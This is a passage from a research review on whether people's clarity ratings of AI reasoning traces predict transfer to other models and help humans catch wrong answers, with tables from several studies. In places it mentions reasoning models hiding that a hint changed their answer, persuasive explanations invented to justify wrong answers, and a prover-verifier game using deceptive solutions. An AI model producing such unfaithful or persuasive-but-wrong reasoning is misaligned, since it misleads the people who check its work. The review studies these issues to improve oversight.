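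Sivakumaran and colleagues also found that the choice of listeners mattered. As one measure of faithfulness, they recorded how often the speaker reported following a hint that had changed its answer. Full REMUL raised this rate by about three percentage points over the untrained model on both tests they checked. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, the gains were less than one point. With only one listener, picked at random, the rate fell slightly on one test and rose by about one point on the other. A variety of listeners presumably makes it harder for the speaker to succeed by relying on one model's habits.

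A related method does have human ratings. In *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models for function calling, which means turning a user's request into an exact command for an outside tool. For example, a weather tool may require the location as "San Francisco, CA" and a unit of temperature. A model can choose the right tool and still fail by leaving out the state.

R2IF rewards a model for three things. The largest reward is for a correct command. Another is for reasoning that states the format each value must have and how to convert the user's words into it. The third depends on a student model, a version of Llama-3.2-3B:

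reward = student's success rate after reading the reasoning − its success rate without it

This is a direct measure of transfer accuracy. Eight evaluators also rated reasoning from four versions of Llama-3.2-3B on five tasks each, using the same headings as Bhambri and colleagues. The next table combines these ratings with results from two function-calling tests, BFCL and ACEBench, and gives the student's gains in percentage points.

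| Training | Accuracy on BFCL | Student's gain, BFCL | Student's gain, ACEBench | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | −20 | −44 | 2.91 |
| Correct commands only | 64.3% | −12 | −39 | 2.51 |
| ToolRL, an earlier method | 66.3% | −18 | −39 | 2.93 |
| R2IF | 72.2% | +5 | −28 | 4.81 |

R2IF came first on every measure, with a very large lead in the ratings. This initially appears to strongly support a link between clarity and transfer. Across the four versions, the correlation between the average rating and the student's gain on BFCL is 0.88.

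That figure depends entirely on R2IF. Among the other three versions, the correlation is −0.96, because the version people rated lowest helped the student most, or at least harmed it least. Neither correlation is reliable with so few versions. The student also usually did better without any reasoning. Even R2IF's traces lowered the student's success on ACEBench by 28 points, and their benefit on BFCL came largely from requests that no available tool could meet.

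The reward for explaining formats could account for the high ratings on its own, without the student. It trains the model to explain how it chose each value, which is what a person would want to see. Cheng, Wang and colleagues removed each reward in turn and found that both contributed to accuracy, but they didn't collect ratings for those versions. Their paper doesn't describe the evaluators or report whether they knew which version they were rating.

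People rated longer traces higher here, whereas in Bhambri and colleagues' study they rated longer traces lower. R2IF's traces averaged 163 tokens on BFCL, compared with between 92 and 119 for the three versions that people rated much lower. R1's unpopular traces in the Bhambri study often ran to more than 250 words. People may dislike reasoning that leaves too much out as well as reasoning that rambles, but the two studies used different tasks, so they are hard to compare directly.

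Training a model only for correct answers seems to make its reasoning less readable, and the studies that tried this agree. It made solutions harder for people to check in the OpenAI experiment, lowered the model judge's legibility scores in REMUL, and led to the lowest human ratings in the R2IF study. Giving the model a reader to satisfy seems to counteract this effect.

### Why these results can all be true

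The word "transfer" covers several different processes in these studies. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, a receiver reads a trace about the question it is answering. This is transfer by prompting, and one way to measure it is

gain from reading = accuracy with the question and the trace − accuracy with the question alone

In Bhambri and colleagues' experiments, the trace changes the model itself. The student sees thousands of traces during training and then has to answer new questions by writing its own. This is transfer by training:

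gain from training = accuracy after training with traces − accuracy after training without them

The same trace can work well in a prompt and badly as training data. The template traces from CoTemp QA quote the statement that contains the answer, so almost any model that read one would probably answer that question correctly. But training on them lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.3% to 52.9%. Nobody has published a test of how well models answer after reading these traces. If the results were as expected, the traces that people rated highest would be among the best for prompting and the worst for training.

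Aggarwal and colleagues showed that a receiver often adopts the wrong answer when it reads a trace with a planted error. But a student trained on incorrect templates can still do well, because every example ends with the right answer and the student can learn to ignore what comes before it.

Clear reasoning can help a model that reads a trace more than one that trains on it. The model reading the trace needs the steps for one particular question, in an order it can follow. Training should instead teach a model a method it can repeat on other questions, and long, untidy reasoning may do this well because it includes the searching and checking that a polished explanation leaves out. In the kidney example, the model reading the trace needs this patient's weight and creatinine level in the right places, while the model being trained needs to learn to look up each value and adjust for sex.

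REMUL, R2IF and the prover-verifier game involve a third process, in which the model writing the reasoning adapts to its reader. Reducing the model's reward whenever its readers make mistakes encourages it to supply missing steps and avoid distractions, which can also help people. The benefit depends on the reader's task. When a listener only has to match the speaker's answer, training rewards agreement even if the answer is wrong. Training with a verifier that also sees deceptive solutions instead rewards reasoning in which errors are easier to find.

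Bhambri and colleagues' results don't contradict Pal and colleagues' correlation, because Pal and colleagues never trained a model on the traces that people rated. The supporting studies suggest that making reasoning easier for models can make it easier for people. But none of them selected traces that people found clear and tested whether those helped other models more, so they don't show that users can treat clarity as a sign that reasoning will transfer.

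## What are people judging when they call reasoning clear?

People who rate a trace for clarity usually only read it, so their scores depend heavily on how it felt to read. Psychologists know that this feeling can be a poor guide to what someone has understood.

### From easy reading to a feeling of understanding

Familiar words, short sentences and a tidy layout increase processing fluency, the feeling of ease in reading. Readers often don't notice where this ease comes from, so they may mistake it for understanding and rate a reasoning trace highly.

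When a survey asks whether a trace was easy to follow, ease is the right thing to report. But Pal and colleagues also asked whether the answer followed from the steps and whether readers felt they had understood, and a feeling of ease isn't enough to answer either question. That feeling could explain why the average answers to their questions were so closely correlated, though the better-liked traces may also have actually been easier to understand.

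People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that someone asked how a device works may judge whether they could operate it, which is easier than judging whether they know how its parts interact. Similarly, someone rating the kidney trace without knowing the formula could judge whether they got lost, which is easy, instead of whether they see why the trace gives 34, which is hard.

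The classic evidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil, who in 2002 described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain things in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

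People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, later described laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and said that most people overestimate what they understand. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining something unrelated also exposes this overestimation.

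A clarity survey collects only the first rating. Someone could give the kidney trace top marks and then be unable to say why the formula divides by creatinine. However, most of that trace is a procedure, and the illusion is weaker for procedures, so readers are probably better at judging whether they could repeat the arithmetic than whether they know why it works.

### Students who felt they learned more

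In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared students' feeling of understanding with their exam-style results. They studied introductory university physics, using lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors and active classes with the same content and handouts. The researchers assigned students at random, and each student attended one class of each kind, according to Meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*.

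The students scored higher on tests after the active classes but thought they had learned more from the lectures. They also enjoyed the lectures more and found them easier to follow, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result. Almost 150 Harvard students took part in all.

Reading a polished trace is more like attending a lecture than solving a problem in class, so readers seem likely to make a similar mistake. But the two kinds of class differed in effort as well as fluency, and students may have mistaken the greater effort of active classes for a sign that they were learning badly. The experiment shows that people can misjudge which of two ways of learning teaches them more, but it doesn't show that smooth delivery caused the mistake.

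Later studies have found mixed evidence for this pattern. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in lecture-based classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in active-learning classes. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. One possible explanation given in the paper is that medical students, who already had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, are better at judging their own learning. If so, experienced raters might also be less easily misled by a fluent reasoning trace.

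### People solving problems with AI reasoning

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared the effects of AI reasoning on people's opinions and on their results. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic problems and required them to consult a chatbot on each one. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third group saw a full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved, and the researchers promised a small bonus for an exact estimate.

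GPT-5 provided the answers for the first two groups and the summaries. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, so the third group's traces came from GPT-OSS-20B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten.

| Average for each group | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
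| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Clarity, efficiency and ease of use (−3 to 3) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Interest, excitement and novelty (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust the chatbot more and find it more appealing, but didn't help them solve more problems. This is the cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5. The group with full traces rated the chatbot significantly higher for clarity and ease than the answer-only group, but solved 0.7 fewer problems. The length of the traces, GPT-OSS's writing style or the extra button could explain these results, since all three changed together.

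GPT-OSS-20B also wrote the traces that participants in Pal and colleagues' study liked least. Giving reasons can evidently make a chatbot seem clearer than giving none, even when people find those reasons less clear than others.

All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.7 to 2.4 problems on average. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their real scores (0.07 to 0.10). Participants who said they monitored their own thinking carefully while working with AI were slightly more overconfident.

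Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to processing fluency. In their study, participants who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, and trust made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for this.

Their results give this explanation only limited support. The three groups gave nearly identical estimates of their own scores, so the full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer problems. In the researchers' statistical model, appeal explains only about a fifth of that group's extra overestimation. Interest and excitement are also different from ease of reading. Because the researchers measured appeal and self-estimates in the same session, people may have liked the chatbot more because they believed they had done well.

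Participants' comments suggest a simpler reason why the traces didn't help, which is that most people didn't use them to check their own answers. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the chatbot, and 31% used the trace as a guide to work through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% found the traces a burden, and one participant called them "so incredibly long".

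### Can readers tell which steps matter?

Following an argument includes seeing which steps depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this with AI reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 easy school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time from each trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence, with random sampling switched off so that only the deletion could change the result. If the rewritten sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted one.

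Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and asked which of four marked earlier sentences had affected the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without the correct sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did education or experience with AI.

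Agreement between readers wasn't a reliable guide either. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model would have started by considering what to find first. An earlier sentence in the trace that gives the length of each sprint looks like the obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem.

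A person who chose the obvious sentence would have understood the mathematics. The low scores therefore show that people are bad at guessing how a model uses its own text, not that they failed to follow the argument. Participants also didn't rate clarity, so the results can't show whether clearer traces are more misleading.

People scored 38% on R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's. Since 21% is below chance, people's expectations led them towards the wrong sentences on the Qwen questions.

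Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used language models as the readers and tested whether they could tell which steps had changed a model's final answer. Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by its advantage:

advantage = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

Here the final answer is the one the model originally gave, right or wrong. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point. In one geometry solution, the model raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, which left the chance unchanged. Later, in very similar words, it raised the possibility that point A was in the wrong place. This increased the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, because the mistake was real.

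The main tests used solutions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote for problems from mathematics collections. Only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Four Qwen models of the same size or larger then tried to identify these steps from the text. On new problems from the same collections, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

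Training the judges on measured values helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones. In wrong solutions, 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps that each trained judge ranked most important really were important, close to the highest achievable figure of just over 60%. In right solutions, only 8–16% were, compared with an achievable 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge partly because the important step is often the one that states the final answer. The study didn't test people, who might do better or worse than these judges.

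A step with no advantage can still be necessary to the argument. A capable model would probably reach 34 from any point in the kidney trace, so none of the steps would have an advantage. But a reader who doesn't know the formula couldn't get the right answer without the step that multiplies by 0.85.

Both studies measured which steps mattered to the model that wrote the trace, but transfer depends on what the receiving model needs. People's sense of which steps are essential could be a good guide to what the receiver needs even if it is a poor guide to what mattered to the writer, so both studies offer only limited evidence about transfer.

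### Earlier tests of ratings

Before reasoning models, researchers tested whether people's ratings of AI explanations were a good sign that the explanations worked. They usually judged this by simulatability, or whether a person can predict what a model will do with a new input. Hong and Roth later had a language model make the predictions instead.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of simple models. Some models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. In one version of the test, they read an explanation of the model's output, rated it from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave that output, and predicted the output for an altered input.

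The ratings didn't clearly predict success. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and −2.6 and 5.3 points for incomes. Hase and Bansal point out that these results don't rule out a relationship. At the upper end of these ranges, explanations rated 7 would lead to correct predictions around 30 percentage points more often than those rated 1, which would be very useful.

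The averages for whole methods look more promising. The correlation between a method's average rating and its average benefit, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.5 for both film reviews and incomes, but with only five methods, neither is close to significant. One method that combined the other four had the second-highest ratings for both, but didn't clearly improve people's predictions for either.

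Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied a similar test to explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated related questions like this one and had people work out from the explanation how the model should answer. They then calculated

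precision = predictions that match the model's real answers ÷ all predictions

GPT-4 once said it would be hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, yet it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

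On yes-or-no questions like these, average precision was about 80%. The measure could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify answers they had not chosen.

Separately, people rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388). This sample-level correlation is based on four explanations of each question, so it avoids the problem with averages in Pal and colleagues' study.

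The true relationship could still be somewhat stronger, because noise in the precision scores would push the correlation towards zero. Each score depends on at most ten related questions, and people could make a prediction for only some of them. Plausibility also differs from clarity, and both models are now several generations old.

### What a rating can still reveal

People's opinions of reasoning depend on more than fluency. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities predict which of two answers people prefer. The researchers used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, and 80 from a smaller test. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample by hand. The researchers then estimated how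 much each quality helped predict people's choices.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the most consistent predictors. Completeness, defined as explaining all the necessary steps or evidence, was among the top five qualities in seven of the eight analyses. It came first when the researchers scored the Chatbot Arena answers by hand. Being well written, clear and free of grammatical mistakes was never in the top five. This may be because nearly all the answers were well written, so they differed little in this quality.

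People in these data chose between whole answers, so the results don't directly show what determines a clarity rating. They do suggest that readers notice missing steps and dislike them. Other obstacles also lower ratings, as with the raw R1 traces that Bhambri and colleagues' participants found very tiring.

A high rating may only mean that the reader didn't notice a gap, so low ratings may be more informative, especially if the rater can say what went wrong.

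## What happens when raters cannot check the reasoning?

Many of the 15 people who rated reasoning traces for Pal and colleagues lacked the medical knowledge to check them. They could judge little more than how the text read, which is an unreliable guide to whether the reasoning is correct because people tend to believe text that is easy to read, an effect called processing fluency. People often turn to AI because they lack the relevant knowledge.

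### Exam problems that readers mostly couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues tested such readers. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems at this level. They judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answer to each problem was correct. The researchers chose the problems so that every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

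The researchers planned for 25 people in each of five groups. Every group saw the problems and R1's answers, with different supporting text:

- One group saw nothing else.
- One group saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- One group saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, in under 250 words.
- One group saw an explanation of why the answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3 wrote these explanations afterwards, for wrong answers as well as right ones.
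- One group saw arguments for and against the answer, each of up to 250 words.

The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. They could reduce this to zero by accepting only one answer they were sure of, so it helps to also look at right and wrong answers separately.

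| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 44% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

Full traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong answers where it was.

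False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the share of its answers that are right, and people accept a share r of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, then

false trust = w(1 − p) ÷ (w(1 − p) + rp)

In this experiment the AI was right half the time (p = 0.5). If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, false trust would fall from 42% to 7% for readers of full traces and from 47% to 9% for people who saw only answers. The high figures in the table therefore don't predict how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use.

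### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers after reading them, right or wrong. They also report in their introduction that these texts significantly increased false trust compared with answers alone.

The results for full traces don't fit either statement. Acceptance rose only for right answers, and false trust was highest in the group that saw only answers. The researchers also say that arguments for and against were the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers was 21 points both for that group and for the group with full traces. The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of right answers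 by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

The groups were too small for these results to show that traces are informative. The researchers' significance tests compare each group only with the one that saw arguments on both sides, not full traces with answers alone. The published percentages correspond to 75 of 100 right answers accepted with traces and 58 of 96 without. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. For wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so traces could have led raters to accept more wrong answers. The increase in the difference column, from 6 points to 21, has a p-value of about 0.13. These calculations overstate the precision of the results because they treat several judgments by one person as independent.

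The case for showing arguments on both sides is also weaker than it looks. In one analysis, people who saw these arguments judged answers correctly significantly more often than people who saw only answers (p = 0.032). But when the researchers compared the two groups' accuracy directly, they found a gap of 7.3 percentage points, with an interval (−2.6 to 17.0) that includes zero. The significant result comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Allowing for those differences would normally make a comparison between groups less certain, so it is odd that this model gave the smaller p-value.

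Raters accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they saw arguments on both sides. A reader who can't find the flaw in a calculation may still benefit from a list of places where it could be. But some of the objections were generic. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry property or forget a factor of a half.

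### How much the reader already knows

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each group then judged R1's answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
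| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Explanation for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who thought they knew the solution did best with the answer alone or a summary. Palod and colleagues suggest that these people can check an answer themselves and have little need for an explanation. They recommend arguments on both sides for less confident readers. Readers given those arguments did slightly better on problems they thought they might solve, but on problems people couldn't solve, readers of full traces had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (44%, against 46% with arguments on both sides). Gaps of two points are far too small to choose between the formats.

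The first column deserves little weight. Based on the percentages, it covers 35 judgments by people who saw only answers, but only 11 by people who saw full traces and 13 by people who saw arguments on both sides. Participants reported their knowledge before they saw any AI output, so the answer-only group seems to have started with an advantage.

The groups are easier to compare without the problems that people said they knew. Accuracy was then 47% with answers alone, slightly worse than guessing, and 60% both with full traces and with arguments on both sides. This comparison wasn't planned in advance and still doesn't account for each person making several judgments, but it is evidence against calling traces uninformative.

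R1's traces may have helped because they were untidy. They contain doubts, repeated checks and changes of approach, which readers can notice even if they can't follow the chemistry. Summaries remove most of these signs. They also produced a smaller difference between right and wrong answers than full traces did (15 points, compared with 21), though this could easily be due to chance. If the untidiness did help, making reasoning more pleasant to read by tidying it would also remove some of what an inexpert reader can use.

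### Feeling that the reasoning helped

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants who had seen supporting text whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This question is similar to the confidence item in Pal and colleagues' survey. Palod and colleagues publish enough percentages to reconstruct how these ratings related to whether the model's answer was correct.

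| Text shown | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when it was wrong | Wrong answers accepted if the text seemed helpful | Wrong answers accepted if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 51% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 71% | 18% |
| Explanation for the answer | 84% | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 76% | 69% | 45% | 50% |

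The first two columns of percentages are the study's most important evidence about clarity ratings because they show that people's feeling of understanding did not closely track correctness. The gap between right and wrong answers in how often people rated the reasoning helpful was 11 points for full traces, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.11), and 2 points for one-sided explanations. DeepSeek-V3 had to invent a justification for every wrong answer, and people said that 82% of those justifications helped them understand.

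Finding a trace helpful was much more closely related to whether readers accepted an answer. Readers who found a trace helpful accepted 84% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 22% for readers who didn't. This may not be why they accepted the answers, because participants judged each answer before rating the trace. Those who had just decided that an answer was right may have been more inclined to say that the reasoning made sense.

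People also rated one-sided explanations as helpful most often (83% of the time) and full traces least often (57%). Readers felt they understood R1's reasoning best from the one-sided explanations, even though a different model wrote them and had no part in producing the answer.

### When readers can find the mistakes

Ratings may be more informative when readers can check the steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, by Lim, Shin and Hong, used easier problems: school arithmetic, factual questions with the relevant passages supplied, and short logic puzzles. GPT-5 answered each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it got right in all six. They then added a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of the reasoning traces and checked each one by hand.

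Each of the 50 participants worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. For one problem, they looked for errors, and for another, they rated how easy the reasoning was to understand and how much they would rely on it. At the end, they chose the format they liked best overall.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
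|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| A reusable template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, people saw errors in 19.2% of correct traces and located only 57.1% of real errors. They located 95.5% with plain step-by-step reasoning.

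Lim and colleagues present this as a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them. But plain reasoning also had the highest rating for ease of understanding, so the conflict doesn't extend to clarity. Across the six formats, ease of understanding had a correlation of only 0.08 with preference, 0.48 with errors located and −0.79 with false alarms. With only six formats, the last two correlations are not statistically significant, but both are in the direction that would support relying on clarity ratings.

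Pal and colleagues asked participants to rank traces from most to least "understandable", which measures ease of understanding more than preference. Studies that only ask which reasoning people like may therefore be a poor substitute for studies that ask people to rate its clarity.

Some of the differences between formats are better supported than others. No format had more than 50 judgments in the error task. The published percentages are consistent with raters locating 21 of 22 errors with plain reasoning and 12 of 21 with the plan, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The false alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 of 26 for the plan, a difference that could easily be chance. The plan led in popularity by 13 votes to 11. Each format also needed its own prompt, so the traces differed in length and detail as well as structure.

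People had only a rough idea of which formats helped them find errors. The largest group, 16 of the 50, chose plain reasoning as the best format for detecting that an error existed. The series of smaller questions was the most popular choice for locating the error. People located 90.5% of errors with that format, but they also raised the most false alarms.

Raters agreed even less about which steps were important. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the step that led most directly to the answer, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. Two people who both find a trace clear may therefore understand its argument differently.

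### The same reasoning on a different screen

Changing how reasoning is displayed can make it easier to check, even when its content stays the same. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four displays and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong. One display was ordinary text, and the other three let students move through highlighted steps, lines of code, or a diagram that connected each quantity to the ones it came from.

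| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues found that all three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time weren't significant.

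The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average student with any of the displays. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also gives little information about false alarms, which were the main problem with the popular formats in Lim and colleagues' study. Identifying the faulty step is a better test because students can't do it by simply marking everything as wrong. The improvement on that test was also larger, from 66.1% to 85.2%.

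The paper reports identical overall test results for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The separate comparisons between displays have their own values and are more credible.

Students who used the diagram also gave the highest ratings for understanding and for help in finding errors, so the ratings agreed with the results. A model that receives a trace gets only the text, so colour, layout and buttons can raise a person's clarity rating and ability to find errors without affecting transfer. Researchers who compare clarity and transfer would need to show every trace in the same plain display.

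*Seeing the Reasoning* (2026) found that people checking factual claims trusted an AI more and followed its advice more often when its reasoning expressed certainty, and less when it expressed doubt. Changing how the reasoning appeared, for instance after a delay or only on demand, had no significant effect. Correct reasoning also increased trust, so readers weren't responding to tone alone. But a model can express certainty about a wrong answer, and readers who can't check the reasoning have few ways to discount that certainty.

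### Would experts give more useful ratings?

Raters who know the subject could avoid some of these problems, but there seems to be no published study in which experts and laypeople rate the clarity of the same reasoning traces. The nearest comparison concerns medical advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

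The physicians rated logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm and whether the answer conveyed the right degree of urgency. They saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most criteria. The laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand, how trustworthy they seemed and how easily someone could act on them. They gave all three models similarly high marks.

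Laypeople tended to have more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. This could be because a complete answer to a medical question often has to mention exceptions and unlikely causes. Laypeople had more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate.

These two results are suggestive at best. With five ratings by physicians and three by laypeople, there are 15 correlations for each model and 45 in all, so a couple of noticeable ones would appear by chance. The two groups also answered different questions, so the laypeople may have missed the differences in accuracy, or seen them but had nowhere to record them. The clearest finding is that favourable lay ratings didn't distinguish between answers that physicians could tell apart.

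Even experts disagree when they rate reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI models plan chemistry experiments, two researchers with chemistry expertise rated 60 reasoning traces. Their scores for the quality of the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.94 when averaged for each model. On individual traces, the correlation was 0.65. Averaging hides most of the disagreement, so an expert's judgment is much more dependable for deciding which model reasons best than for rating a single trace.

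Disagreement between raters also limits how strong a link with transfer anyone could observe. If transfer could be measured perfectly, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(agreement between raters)

With agreement of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.5 between clarity and transfer would appear as 0.4 in one expert's ratings of individual traces. The measured correlation would be even lower with lay raters who agree less with each other.

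How much raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked. *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports how two groups of raters scored the reasoning of models that interpret medical images. Agreement was 0.92 on whether the reasoning was relevant, but 0.71 on which model's reasoning they preferred overall. The experts gave the two models almost identical marks for correctness (0.753 and 0.750), yet preferred one of them 74% of the time. That model scored higher for completeness (0.86 compared with 0.77). A professional's preference can evidently depend on things other than correctness.

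Experts' agreement on open-ended work can fall close to chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A language model acting as judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. With so few pairs, the model's advantage over the experts is uncertain.

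### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Researchers need reference answers to calculate transfer accuracy or false trust. Experts usually write these answers, and some are wrong. MedCalc-Bench, which supplied the problems for Pal and colleagues' survey, contained some values that its creators later corrected. If a trace is correct but the reference value is wrong, all five receivers can follow the trace to the right answer and still score zero for accuracy. Their agreement then looks like a shared mistake, although consistency is unaffected.

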